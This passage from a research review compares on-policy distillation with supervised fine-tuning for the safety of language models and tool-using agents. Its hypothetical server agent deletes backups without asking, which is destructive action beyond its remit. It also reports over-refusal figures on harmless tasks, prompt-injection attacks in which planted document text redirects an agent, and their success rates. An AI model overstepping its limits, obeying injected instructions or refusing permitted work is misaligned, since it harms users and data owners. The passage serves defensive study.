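| Student, OPD from SafeLM-1.7B | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |

Before the arithmetic training, the two distilled students differed only on HarmBench, at 0.62% and 1.25%, a gap that would be two answers on a test of 320 requests. Ordinary safety training alone had already brought the student down to 2.58%, which left almost no room for a better method to improve on it. After the arithmetic training, the off-policy student was three times as likely to give a harmful answer as the on-policy one, and slightly worse than the student that had received no distillation.

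A measurement taken before the arithmetic training suggests why. Shang and colleagues took places where the original student had written harmful words and checked how likely each trained model was to write them there. The on-policy student gave those words almost as little probability as the safety-pretrained model did, while the off-policy student had lowered their probability far less. If later training weakens the off-policy student's opening refusal, it is partway through a harmful answer, like the agent that has already deleted a folder, and the teacher's text gave it little practice there. This account fits the numbers, although Shang and colleagues did not track how the opening words of the replies changed during fine-tuning.

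The benefit depended on both student rollouts and a teacher whose own safety holds up under fine-tuning. With an ordinary safety-trained model as the teacher, OPD left the student at 15.82% after the arithmetic training, the worst result in the table.

The advantage also shrinks as the later training includes more harmful data. In another test, Shang and colleagues replaced part of the arithmetic data with harmful questions and answers, then measured how often a new set of harmful requests succeeded. With no harmful data, the on-policy student scored 21.4% and the student with ordinary safety training 38.4%. With 10% harmful data, the scores were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upward the gap was gone. SafeLM-1.7B still scored only 23.2% at the 20% level, so the student had acquired just part of its teacher's resistance. This test had no off-policy student, so it doesn't show whether the gap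 between the two forms of distillation also closes.

The tests on larger students didn't include training on the teacher's text, so they can't show that the student's own rollouts were necessary. They do support using a safety-pretrained teacher. After the arithmetic training, OPD brought a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 11.57%, compared with 18.74% for ordinary safety training, and an 8-billion-parameter one to 11.86%, compared with 16.66%. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, reached 8.82% after fine-tuning on science questions, compared with 33.26%.

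None of the other three papers fine-tuned its models on unrelated data after safety training. If the pattern is general, comparing SFT and OPD only at the end of safety training could miss most of the difference between them.

### Comparisons where SFT kept up

The best evidence for SFT comes from *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained three vision-language models. For the SFT data, several frontier models answered the safety-related requests, a judge model picked the best answers, and the model being trained rewrote them in its own style. The table compares SFT with plain OPD on six safety tests, where higher is safer. The first two rows show how often judges considered the trained model's answer safer than the original model's.

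| Test (SFT / OPD) | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 59.59 / 62.14 | 74.53 / 76.23 | 77.67 / 79.29 |
| SPA-VL | 51.70 / 58.11 | 73.58 / 70.19 | 80.60 / 83.77 |
| SIUO | 60.48 / 60.48 | 72.46 / 73.05 | 44.65 / 43.71 |
| MSS-Bench | 71.50 / 69.50 | 80.67 / 75.67 | 65.82 / 60.67 |
| VLSBench | 79.92 / 79.61 | 90.14 / 90.36 | 73.64 / 73.98 |
| VLGuard | 73.70 / 74.30 | 81.80 / 83.00 | 77.05 / 80.30 |

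OPD gave the safer model in 11 of the 18 comparisons, SFT in 6, and one was a tie. On average, OPD led by about 0.3 points, which is negligible. SFT won by 2 to 5 points with every model on MSS-Bench, one of the six benchmarks. MSS-Bench tests whether a model recognizes danger that depends on the circumstances of a request, so it is close to the server problem. SFT also did less damage to mathematical reasoning in Qwen3-VL-4B, whose score on one test fell from 74.8 to 69.4 after SFT and to 64.1 after OPD.

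The two methods nearly tied because the teacher in the OPD runs was the SFT model itself, so OPD had no source of safety that SFT lacked. Wen and colleagues then tried a different teacher, trained to answer with a written list of safety principles in its context, and kept those principles there while it scored the student. The resulting student was safer than the SFT model in 17 of 18 comparisons, by about 9 points on average. The choice of teacher mattered far more here than the switch from fixed text to rollouts.

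Using a prompted copy of the student as the teacher, as OPSA does, produced a safer but less helpful model than SFT. In a pilot study on Qwen3-VL-4B, Wen and colleagues gave the safety principles to a frozen copy of the student and trained the student with reverse KL. The student was safer than the SFT model on all six tests, scoring 99.5 on VLSBench against 79.9. But on BeaverTails-V, judges rated its answers more helpful than the original model's only 25.0% of the time, against 56.5% for SFT. Its answers had become short and formulaic. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, which becomes terse and cautious when given the principles, and to reverse KL, which amplifies the change.

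OPSA's tests could have missed a loss like this. They check whether the model refuses harmless requests, and they give full marks to a curt refusal of a harmful one. An agent that stops at the backups without explaining why would also get full marks on such a test.

*PolicyAlign* also compares its method with SFT. Its student trains on its own rollouts, and its teacher is a copy of itself that can read a written safety policy, while the SFT model trains on safe answers written by a stronger outside model. The table gives the average attack success rate on four tests and the share of XSTest requests that the model answered in full.

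| Model | Attack success, SFT | Attack success, OPD | XSTest, SFT | XSTest, OPD | XSTest, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.62% | 4.73% | 73.2% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.03% | 6.95% | 81.6% | 88.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.65% | 2.99% | 80.0% | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.28% | 5.61% | 67.2% | 87.6% | 94.8% |

OPD reduced attack success by only 0.7 to 1.7 points more than SFT did, but its models answered 7 to 20 points more of the requests that test over-refusal. OPD also preserved more general ability on all four models. The pattern was similar in specialized fields. After training on a financial safety policy, the SFT model answered 85.6% of harmless finance questions in full, while the OPD model answered 99.3%, close to the original model's 99.9%. SFT had the lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak with LLaMA-3.2-3B (9.50% against 11.18%) and with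 Qwen2.5-14B (4.55% against 4.75%).

Part of OPD's advantage in *PolicyAlign* comes from training on the requests where the policy changes the model's answer most. When the researchers picked requests at random instead, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.4% to 25.9% on WildJailbreak and from about 16% to 28.0% on another test, Fortress. Attack success on the SFT model was 13.7% on WildJailbreak and 17.8% on Fortress, so OPD without the filter did clearly worse than SFT. The paper doesn't make clear whether the SFT model's training requests were filtered the same way.

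*PolicyAlign* suggests that a student can become safer than a prompted copy of the original model. Qwen2.5-7B had an average attack success rate of 19.3% with the policy in its prompt, while the trained student had 7.0% without the policy. The teacher in this method is a slowly updated average of the student, so it improves during training. OPSA keeps its teacher frozen, and Fu and colleagues leave updating the teacher to future work.

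### What else changed along with the prefixes

To test whether OPD is safer because the student trains on its own prefixes, an experiment should change only who writes the prefixes. The experiments in these papers each changed something else as well.

Shang and colleagues changed the prefixes and the direction of the KL divergence at the same time. Their on-policy student trained on its own text with reverse KL over its 16 most likely tokens, while their off-policy student trained on the teacher's text with forward KL. Reverse KL is good at enforcing prohibitions, so the drop in harmful words, and perhaps some of the lasting safety, could come from the KL direction rather than the prefixes. They did not test reverse KL on the teacher's text or forward KL on the student's own text.

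OPSA and ThinkSafe differ in several ways. In OPSA, the student writes the prefixes, and the target is the teacher's full distribution instead of one sampled token. ThinkSafe filters out unsafe answers, while OPSA trains on whatever the student writes. The instructions also differ, at least on harmless requests, where OPSA's teacher is told to be helpful and ThinkSafe's model gets no extra instruction. That instruction alone might explain why Qwen3-0.6B refused 7.6% of WildBenign requests after OPSA and 24.4% after ThinkSafe. On harmful requests, it is unclear whether ThinkSafe used the context that OPSA's search selected.

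The KL direction doesn't explain the safety gap between OPSA and ThinkSafe on Qwen3-0.6B. Fu and colleagues write OPSA's objective as forward KL but used an equal-weight sum of forward and reverse KL in their main experiments. In their ablation on this model, OPSA's safety score was 88.80 with forward KL and at least 88.18 with either reverse KL or the sum, against 82.69 for ThinkSafe.

Of the comparisons in the four papers, the one between the forward-KL version and ThinkSafe comes closest to isolating the effect of on-policy training. Since SFT behaves like forward KL, the two methods train the student in much the same way but from different prefixes. The 6.1-point difference therefore supports on-policy training, though it comes from one small model and one seed, and the filter and the teacher's instructions also differed between the methods.

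Fu and colleagues also found that the OPSA student was closer to the safety-prompted teacher than the ThinkSafe student was, most visibly in the opening tokens of the reply. ThinkSafe had made several openers like "Sure" less likely, but not the formatting marks that often begin a structured answer. Because OPSA trains the student to match the safety-prompted teacher, the closer match is expected and is only weak evidence for their explanation of the safety tax.

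A clean experiment would use one teacher with one set of instructions. The teacher and the student would each write responses to the same list of requests. Training would then apply the same divergence, over the same candidate tokens, to equal amounts of text from each source. Neither source should go through a safety filter, since removing the student's unsafe rollouts would remove the cases that on-policy training is meant to correct. The teacher must also be a different model from the SFT student, unlike in Wen and colleagues' comparison.

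To address the weaknesses of the existing studies, the experiment also needs several random seeds, a separate set of requests for choosing the checkpoint, and tests of helpfulness as well as refusal. It should measure safety before and after harmless fine-tuning, because the difference between Shang and colleagues' two students appeared only afterward. Generalized knowledge distillation already has the necessary control, the student-data fraction $\lambda$. A developer would train with $\lambda$ at 0 and again at 1 using the same divergence, then repeat both runs with the other KL direction.

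## Does the teacher's scoring stay reliable over many tool calls?

The evidence so far suggests that the teacher's scoring gets less reliable as a run goes on. In OPD, the teacher scores a history that the student wrote, and after many tool calls that history may be unlike anything the teacher would produce. The teacher's probabilities can then spread over many options, or they can stay concentrated but agree with the student for a bad reason. On the shared server, for example, a teacher that would never have deleted the first folder of backups may still give the second deletion a high probability because it fits the earlier steps.

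### How a bad history hides a disagreement

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TurnOPD*, explain this by splitting each model's next-token distribution into two parts. The text already in the prefix, such as a repeated command or a fixed format, nearly forces one part, which is the same for both models. The models can disagree only in the other part, which is free. If $\lambda$ is the forced share, then

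$$\pi_\theta=\lambda\,p_F+(1-\lambda)\,p_\theta^{\text{free}},\qquad \pi_T=\lambda\,p_F+(1-\lambda)\,p_T^{\text{free}}$$

They prove that the reverse KL between the full distributions is at most $1-\lambda$ times the reverse KL between the free parts.

Suppose that in the free part the student deletes with probability 0.9 and the teacher with probability 0.1, and that both otherwise ask. At the start of a run, the history forces none of the probability. After several deletions in a row, it forces 90% of the probability toward another deletion, leaving 10% free.

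| History | Student's probability of "delete" | Teacher's probability of "delete" | Reverse KL | Score on "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletions yet ($\lambda=0$) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.76 | -2.20 |
| Several deletions ($\lambda=0.9$) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.06 | -0.08 |

The teacher's free preference is the same in both rows, but its score on "delete" is 26 times smaller in the second row. Training would then barely discourage the student from continuing to delete. Thinking Machines' ice-cube example, where the teacher hardly penalized a wrong final answer, shows the same effect within a single reply.

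The two-part model is an assumption, and the proof doesn't show how large $\lambda$ gets in real runs. To check whether a low KL late in a run reflects real agreement, Zhou and colleagues compared failed and successful runs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on ALFWorld, the household simulation, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher already trained on the task by reinforcement learning. Failed runs mostly had lower KL than successful ones, the opposite of what we would expect if KL measured how much correction a student needs, and the difference grew at later turns. Zhou and colleagues think failing students fall into loops, such as repeating an invalid action, which both models can easily predict. In a second task, answering questions with a search tool, failed runs had the higher KL, but the difference shrank at later turns.

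### What happens to the signal turn by turn

*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) measured the teacher's perplexity on the student's tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so a value of 5 means the teacher typically gave the student's token a probability of about one in five. Under plain on-policy distillation, perplexity rose with each turn, and it fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200. The paper concludes that small student errors lead to histories unfamiliar to the teacher, and that longer training doesn't fix this.

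*ATOD* reports a seemingly opposite result with a 1.7-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld. The gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities was smaller at late turns than at early ones. But this didn't mean that the student had learned what to do at late turns, because its uncertainty about its own tokens fell at early turns during training and stayed high at late ones.

The two results are compatible, because the teacher's average surprise at the student's tokens has two components:

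$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[-\log\pi_T(a\mid s)\big]=H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

$H$ is the student's entropy. Perplexity can rise while the KL falls if the student becomes less certain, so high perplexity alone doesn't show that the teacher's scoring is unreliable. TurnOPD's measurements of the teacher's own entropy support this caution, since the teacher was often more certain at later turns on ALFWorld and less certain on the search task.

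Late turns also contribute little to the loss. Many runs end before reaching them, and on ALFWorld the KL at late turns was only 31% to 42% of its size at early turns. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the last third of turns supplied 3.6% to 4.5% of the total loss on ALFWorld and 11% to 13% on the search task, counting only turns that enough runs reached. If the server agent finds the backups at turn 30, the decision to ask will be in this part of the run.

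A large gap between teacher and student doesn't reliably show where the teacher can help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, tested this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student in two simulations, an online store (WebShop) and a set of text-based science experiments (ScienceWorld). From each sampled state, they tried the student's action and the teacher's action in separate runs, and let the student finish both. Among the fifth of decisions with the largest gaps, the teacher's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of cases and success into failure in 10.8%. In 20.6% of these large-gap decisions, the teacher's action led to a state from which the teacher could usually finish the task but the student rarely could.

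### A teacher that can rescue the run

If the student's mistakes carry a run beyond what the teacher can handle, the teacher should also fail when it takes over. Zhao and Yu (2026) tested this in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. They let the untrained student play and found the turns where its thinking differed most from the teacher's. They kept only states from the fifth turn on, where compounding errors should have done the most damage, and let the teacher take over eight times from each.

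| Environment | Student's success | Teacher's success after taking over | Student's lost runs that at least one takeover finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| WebShop | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 18.6% | 27.5% | 51.7% |

The teacher did better than the student in all three environments, but by only 4 to 9 points. The last column looks more impressive partly because the teacher had eight attempts. So the results show that some of these runs were recoverable, but they don't show that drift is harmless.

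More importantly, training on the same teacher's scores didn't teach the student to finish its episodes. After plain OPD, the student still ran out of turns in about a third of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld episodes and in more than half of WebShop episodes, close to the teacher's own rates when it played alone. Zhao and Yu use the term "rollout–scorer gap" for the difference between what the teacher can do and what the student learns from its scores.

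The same probabilities produce the teacher's actions and its scores, but the text before each token differs. When the teacher acts, it writes its own thoughts, chooses actions and sees their results until the episode ends. When it scores, it reads the student's thoughts and rates the next token without seeing how the episode ends. If the student has just written "I should check one more cabinet", opening the cabinet is a sensible next step. Each extra look seems reasonable, but together they use up the turns. Reinforcement learning gives no reward to a run that ends this way, while OPD has no such penalty.

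Zhao and Yu then showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers before it scored the same student text. The teacher's probabilities for the student's hedging and searching words fell by 6% to 17%, compared with 4% to 5% for the rest of the student's thinking. That supports their explanation, but words that committed the student to a choice also became 6% to 11% less likely, so the drop wasn't specific to delay. The probabilities of the action tokens fell by at most 0.5%. On the server, a correction like this would apply mainly to the thoughts before the delete command, and hardly at all to the command.

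### Repairing the scores

Rollout-to-Scorer Distillation (R2S), Zhao and Yu's method, trains the teacher to score as if it had seen a good ending. It has six steps:

1. The untrained student plays the training tasks, and the program finds the turn in each episode where the student's thinking differs most from the teacher's. It keeps up to 2,400 of these states.
2. The teacher takes over eight times from each state and plays to the end, for 19,200 episodes in total.
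3. A check that doesn't use the task reward picks out the successful takeovers. It can be a vote among the takeovers or the judgment of another language model. If enough takeovers pass, the program keeps the shortest one.
4. The original teacher reads that takeover and then scores the rest of the student's own episode, starting from the chosen turn.
5. A copy of the teacher trains to give the same scores without reading the takeover.
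6. The copy's weights are then fixed, and it scores the student in ordinary OPD. The student never sees a takeover.

The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter student. In the second row, the teacher trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on its selected takeovers before it scored the student.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain OPD | 65.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
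| OPD, with a teacher fine-tuned on its takeovers | 76.8% | 46.7% | 41.0% |
| OPD, with an R2S teacher | 81.9% | 55.9% | 47.8% |
| The original teacher, playing alone | 63.1% | 33.5% | 32.0% |

R2S beat plain OPD and three other methods in all twelve combinations of teacher, student and environment. But simple fine-tuning on the takeovers achieved roughly half to two thirds of R2S's advantage over plain OPD, so much of the gain may come from the teacher getting better at the games. Most combinations also had only one training run each. R2S needs an environment that can return to an exact earlier state. Zhao and Yu tested it only on text simulations and Qwen models.

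A developer who wants a safer agent would have to change this recipe. Steps 3 and 4 favor short runs and mark down hedging and searching, and careful behavior can look like either. On the server, checking who owns a folder takes a turn, and asking the owner may take many. The shortest takeover that frees enough disk space would probably be one that deletes the backups without asking, so R2S could teach the scorer to penalize asking. The check in step 3 would have to reject any takeover that does harm, and the program would need another way to choose among those that pass. Plain scores, which leave room for an extra check, may be better for caution than for finishing tasks.

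### Teacher turns that fade out

Guided-OPD, Li and colleagues' own remedy, keeps early runs close to the teacher's distribution. The teacher writes each turn with probability $\beta$, and the student writes it otherwise. $\beta$ starts at 1 and falls to zero over the first 80% of training, after which the student writes everything. Training uses reverse KL on the student's turns and forward KL on the teacher's.

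This pairing suits the server because the teacher's turns would include the question that the student almost never asks, and forward KL pushes the student strongly toward actions it rarely takes. When Li and colleagues swapped the two KL directions, average success for a 1.7-billion-parameter student fell from 19.9% to 15.5%, slightly below the 16.1% that plain OPD reached.

The student also needs to practice without help. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, success was no better than with plain OPD, and it fell as the teacher's share rose. The partial-credit score rose with the teacher's share, so the student got better at intermediate steps but not at finishing tasks. The fading schedule delays the student's practice on its own mistakes but still includes it. On the server, the student would seldom see a history containing a deletion until the teacher had mostly withdrawn, and only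 the last fifth of training would consist entirely of the student's own runs.

Guided-OPD's gains are also uncertain. Li and colleagues report an average success rate 25.5% higher, in relative terms, than plain OPD's, but Guided-OPD beat plain OPD in only six of Zhao and Yu's twelve combinations.

### Giving some turns more weight

Other methods leave the student in control and change how much each turn counts.

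TurnOPD starts by giving every token the same weight, then shifts the weights over training until every turn counts equally. It also limits the length of rollouts, using occasional full-length episodes to find a limit long enough for at least 80% of successful runs. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, the limit alone cut training time from 4.42 to 1.96 hours but left accuracy about the same. The new weights raised accuracy. The limit is a bad trade for safety because the student stops visiting late states. If careful server runs take longer because the agent waits for an answer, the limit would cut those first.

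*ATOD* gives a turn more weight if the teacher and student disagree there or if the student is uncertain. It rescales both signals to between 0 and 1 within each run and combines them:

$$w=1-(1-d)(1-h)$$

Here $d$ is the disagreement and $h$ the uncertainty. A turn with $d=0.1$ and $h=0.8$ gets a weight of 0.82, although weighting by disagreement alone would have nearly removed it. This helps when the student is unsure, but not when it deletes confidently after a history of deletions, because both signals are then low. *ATOD* also adds a task reward that grows during training, so its results don't come from the teacher's scores alone.

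*SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher to judge whole turns. A failed tool call always gets full weight. For any other turn, the teacher reads the history, the student's response and the environment's reply, then labels the turn "skip", "weak" or "strong". The method multiplies the label's weight by the teacher's confidence, which is the average probability of its most likely token across the turn. Judging a whole turn after the server has replied could catch a deletion that the token scores miss. But weighting by confidence has two drawbacks. A repetitive history can make the teacher confident for the wrong reason, and the teacher may be unsure how to report a mistake it has never made, so the method would reduce training at that point.

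The outcome of the run can also guide how much weight each turn gets. OG-OPD, Zhang and colleagues' method, first scales down turns where the gap is larger than at the start of the run. It then picks a turn with a large, sudden gap and lets the student finish the task twice, once after its own action and once after the teacher's. The turn gets extra weight only if the student fails after its own action and succeeds after the teacher's. Fewer than 1% of turns received extra weight, but each training step took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as with plain OPD.

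*ToolOPD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines a method of the same name with reinforcement learning. The teacher reads the finished run and its outcome, then writes a one-line rule. The program compares the teacher's probability for each action token with and without the rule, keeping only the increases after a success and only the decreases after a failure. These changes determine how much credit each action gets. On ALFWorld, the top 20% of turns carried 74.2% of the credit. When the researchers told the teacher the opposite outcome for the same run, the credit changed substantially on 55.2% of ALFWorld turns. They take this as evidence that credit should depend on the outcome, but it also means that a wrong outcome label can lead to wrong credit.

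That label matters in the server example. If success means free disk space, a run that deletes the backups counts as a success. OG-OPD would then give the teacher's question no extra weight, and its first step would already have scaled down the turn where the two models disagreed most. ToolOPD could produce a rule that favors the deletion. Both methods need an outcome label that accounts for the harm.

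The success rates below come from different teachers and test settings, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Test | Plain OPD | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurnOPD, from Zhou and colleagues | ALFWorld, 1.7-billion-parameter student | 83.0% | 86.3% |
| *ATOD*, with a reward | ALFWorld, 1.7-billion-parameter student | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| SAGE-OPD, from Zhou and colleagues | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | not comparable | up to 13.3% higher, in relative terms |
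| OG-OPD, from Zhang and colleagues | WebShop, 1.7-billion-parameter student | 28.0% | 45.7% |
| ToolOPD, from Zhao and colleagues, with a reward | ALFWorld, 1.7-billion-parameter student | 33.5% | 62.6% |

These gains may not carry over to other setups. In its own tests, *ATOD* beat reinforcement learning alone in eight of nine comparisons. When Zhao and colleagues ran *ATOD*, it did worse than reinforcement learning alone in three of six comparisons.

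### Approving a tool call before it runs

All of these methods run the student's tool calls before the teacher's scores can change its behavior. This is harmless in a simulated kitchen, but on a real server, a student that deletes 99.9% of the time would delete the backups in almost every rollout of the first batch that reached them. Reverse KL is also slow to train away an action this common, so the deletions would continue through many more updates. In reinforcement learning, this problem is called unsafe exploration, because the learner has to try actions to learn about them, and some actions do damage.

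*Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* offers the most direct protection against unreliable scoring. The student proposes a short chunk of text, and the teacher checks it token by token, accepting each token that is among its $K$ most likely. The teacher replaces the first token that isn't with its own top choice, the rest of the chunk is discarded, and the student continues from the corrected text. The tool call runs only after the teacher has checked the whole turn. The student is then trained with forward KL on the approved text.

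Most of that text still came from the student. The teacher kept the student's token 90.5% of the time on search tasks and 88.4% on tasks where the agent zooms in on images. Corrections inside tool calls made up less than 1% of tokens in both, but on the image tasks, before any reinforcement learning, a version without them did worse than plain OPD on all six measures. On one measure, accuracy was 61.1% with the full method, 57.9% with plain OPD and 50.0% without those corrections. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

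This check doesn't yet test for safety. In the server example, "delete" is the teacher's second most likely token, with a probability of 0.1, so any $K$ of 2 or more would accept it. After a few deletions, "delete" could become the teacher's most likely token. A safety check would need to test whether the complete command is acceptable, rather than whether it is fairly likely. It could also send irreversible commands to a person.

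The paper acknowledges that approval also keeps the student from reaching the states its rejected calls would have created, so the student gets no practice at recovering from them. The paper leaves that practice to later reinforcement learning, where the student acts freely again and the original risk returns. Running the student on a disposable copy of the server avoids both problems, because the student can make mistakes there and the teacher can score what follows. Approval matters most where no faithful copy exists, such as when an agent sends email to real people.

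### From task success to safety

The evaluations of these eight methods measured whether agents finished tasks and how quickly. None tested whether an agent avoided harm, and Zhang and colleagues warn that better benchmark scores don't establish safety in real use.

Some of their findings should still apply to safety training, because they follow from how token scoring works. A low KL late in a run doesn't prove that the student has learned the teacher's behavior. Late turns contribute little to the loss when few runs reach them, whatever those turns contain. A teacher that acts well from a given state may still score the student's text there too leniently, because the student's own thoughts are already in the context.

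A safe teacher's scores may become lenient after a harmful action, but this is still a conjecture. Deleting one folder after another resembles looping in a household game, but the teacher may react strongly to a deletion because it is such a clear warning sign. Nobody has shown that R2S with a safety check, or approval of whole commands, would produce a safer agent.

A developer can test the first conjecture without training anything. They collect server histories in which the student has already deleted a folder, along with the student's next turn in each. The teacher continues each history several times from the start of that turn, then scores the student's turn. If the teacher also keeps deleting, it is the wrong teacher for this situation, and using its own takeovers to repair its scores won't help. If it stops and reports the damage but barely penalizes the student's next deletion, the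 problem is in the scoring.

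## What has been shown for the safety of tool-using agents?

Four studies trained models for safety and then measured the harm those models did with tools, which *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* and the other work on long runs did not do. Two used SFT on written trajectories, one used OPD, and the fourth fine-tuned an agent on its own rewrites of its failed runs.

A model's safety in chat is a poor guide to its safety with tools. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused nearly 90% or more of the harmful requests in a chat test, but fewer than 20% of the requests in AgentHarm. That benchmark gives an agent simulated tools and asks it to carry out 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts.

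### Refusals from one model, tool use from another

Zhang and colleagues blame the gap on safety training that leaves out agent tasks, so they built a dataset of such tasks. A language model proposed chains of one to five tool actions that could serve a harmful purpose, and 240 chains passed a manual review. With further prompts, they turned each chain into concrete requests, some harmful and some harmless. For example, searching the web, editing a file and posting it online could be plagiarism or ordinary blogging. Because both kinds of request use the same tools, a student that refuses whenever it sees a particular tool would also refuse harmless requests.

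Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals to the harmful requests, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless ones over several steps in a simulated environment with 86 tools. A filter dropped every harmful request that got help and every harmless one that got a refusal. Adding 4,010 tool-use examples from public datasets brought the training set to 18,749 examples. Three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters then trained on this set with SFT. The scores below are the average share of a task that the agent completed.

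| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Score on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, before | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| Ministral-8B, after | 79.5% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 63.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before | 21.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% | 53.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after | 85.8% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small, before | 52.8% | 21.7% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
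| Functionary-Small, after | 88.6% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 53.5% |

In these May 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 86.4% of harmful tasks and 15.9% of harmless ones. The trained models refused harmful tasks about as often but refused fewer harmless ones. Mistral Large wrote the harmless half of the training data, so the data did not include Claude's needless refusals.

The training data needed both its harmless and its harmful examples. When Zhang and colleagues left out the harmless examples, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%. Without the harmful examples, Qwen still completed most of the harmful tasks it had completed before training. Training for much more than one pass through the data also made the models refuse too often.

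The dataset mainly teaches a model to decide at the start of a run whether to carry out the request or refuse it. When a trained model did go ahead with a harmful task, it still scored between 47% and 51% on average, compared with 46% to 67% before training. The models may have accepted some of those tasks because they looked innocent, but there is little sign that the models learned to stop partway.

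This kind of training would not cover the server task, because the request itself is harmless. The simulated environment also has no user who can reply during a run, so the student can't practice asking a question and waiting for the answer.

### What 81 refusals changed

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) cite AgentAlign but do not retest it. They apply SFT to a different kind of agent, which operates a desktop computer by reading screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. Of the 2,740 training trajectories, 2,199 were ordinary tasks, and 460 showed the agent meeting a hazard, such as a phishing page, and finishing the task safely. The other 81, which the researchers curated by hand, were refusals of openly harmful instructions or of tasks with no safe way to finish.

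Qwen3.5-9B was fine-tuned on different mixtures of training data for the same number of steps. OSWorld measures how often the agent completes ordinary computer tasks. OS-BLIND gives the agent harmless instructions in situations where following them can cause harm, and the last column shows how often no harm occurred.

| Training data | OSWorld success | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.8% | 5.0% |
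| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals in place of hazards | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Adding refusals, which made up only 3% of the trajectories, raised the share of runs without harm from 13.0% to 66.3%. OS-BLIND is the closest of these tests to the shared server, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that finishes the task safely from one that refuses or fails. The hazard trajectories teach the more useful skill of working around a danger, but their main visible benefit was on ordinary tasks. Replacing them with more refusals lowered the OSWorld score by 6.5 points.

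The agent also became much safer than Qwen3.7-Plus, which wrote the ordinary trajectories that made up most of the agent's training data. Qwen3.7-Plus avoided harm in only 5.0% of OS-BLIND runs. The agent's safety came from selecting trajectories and adding hand-curated refusals. In plain OPD, Qwen3.7-Plus would have scored the student according to its own unsafe preferences, and filtering finished text could not have removed those preferences. A developer without a safe teacher may therefore do better with SFT on carefully chosen trajectories.

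### A teacher that never reads the planted instruction

Even when its user's request is harmless, an agent that reads web pages, emails or files can come across text that an attacker wrote to take control of it, an attack called prompt injection. The agent should use such text as information and ignore any instructions in it. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to do this with on-policy distillation.

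The teacher is a frozen copy of the student from before training, and its advantage is a cleaner input. For each training example, the researchers build two versions of the same task, one with a planted instruction in the document and one without it. The student answers the attacked version. The teacher then scores the student's tokens as if they were an answer to the clean version:

$$A_t=\log\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t^{\text{clean}})-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t^{\text{attacked}})$$

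Here $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy. The two prefixes contain the same student-written text and differ only in the document. Suppose the student starts to obey the planted instruction with a token it gives a probability of 0.8. The teacher's version of the document doesn't contain the instruction, so the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.001, and the score is about -6.7. Tokens that answer the user's question are likely under both versions and score close to zero. The clean version is needed only during training.

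Peng and colleagues argue that token scores matter because a compromised answer often responds to the user correctly and then also does what the attacker wanted. A single reward for the whole answer can't show which part was wrong. They credit token scores with both improving security and preserving the model's usefulness.

The SecOPD experiments trained Qwen3.6-27B on 19,000 text tasks without tools, taken from a public instruction set. They compared SecOPD with two other defenses on the same model. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of written answers, one that ignores the planted instruction and one that follows it. The other defense uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a judge model gives one reward to each answer the student writes. The comparison did not include supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

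The attack columns show how often the attacker succeeded. The last two columns show how often an agent in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with tools, completed the user's task.

| Defense | Text tasks, fixed attacks | Text tasks, adaptive attack | Agent tasks, fixed attack | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% | 74.0% |
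| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% | 79.8% |

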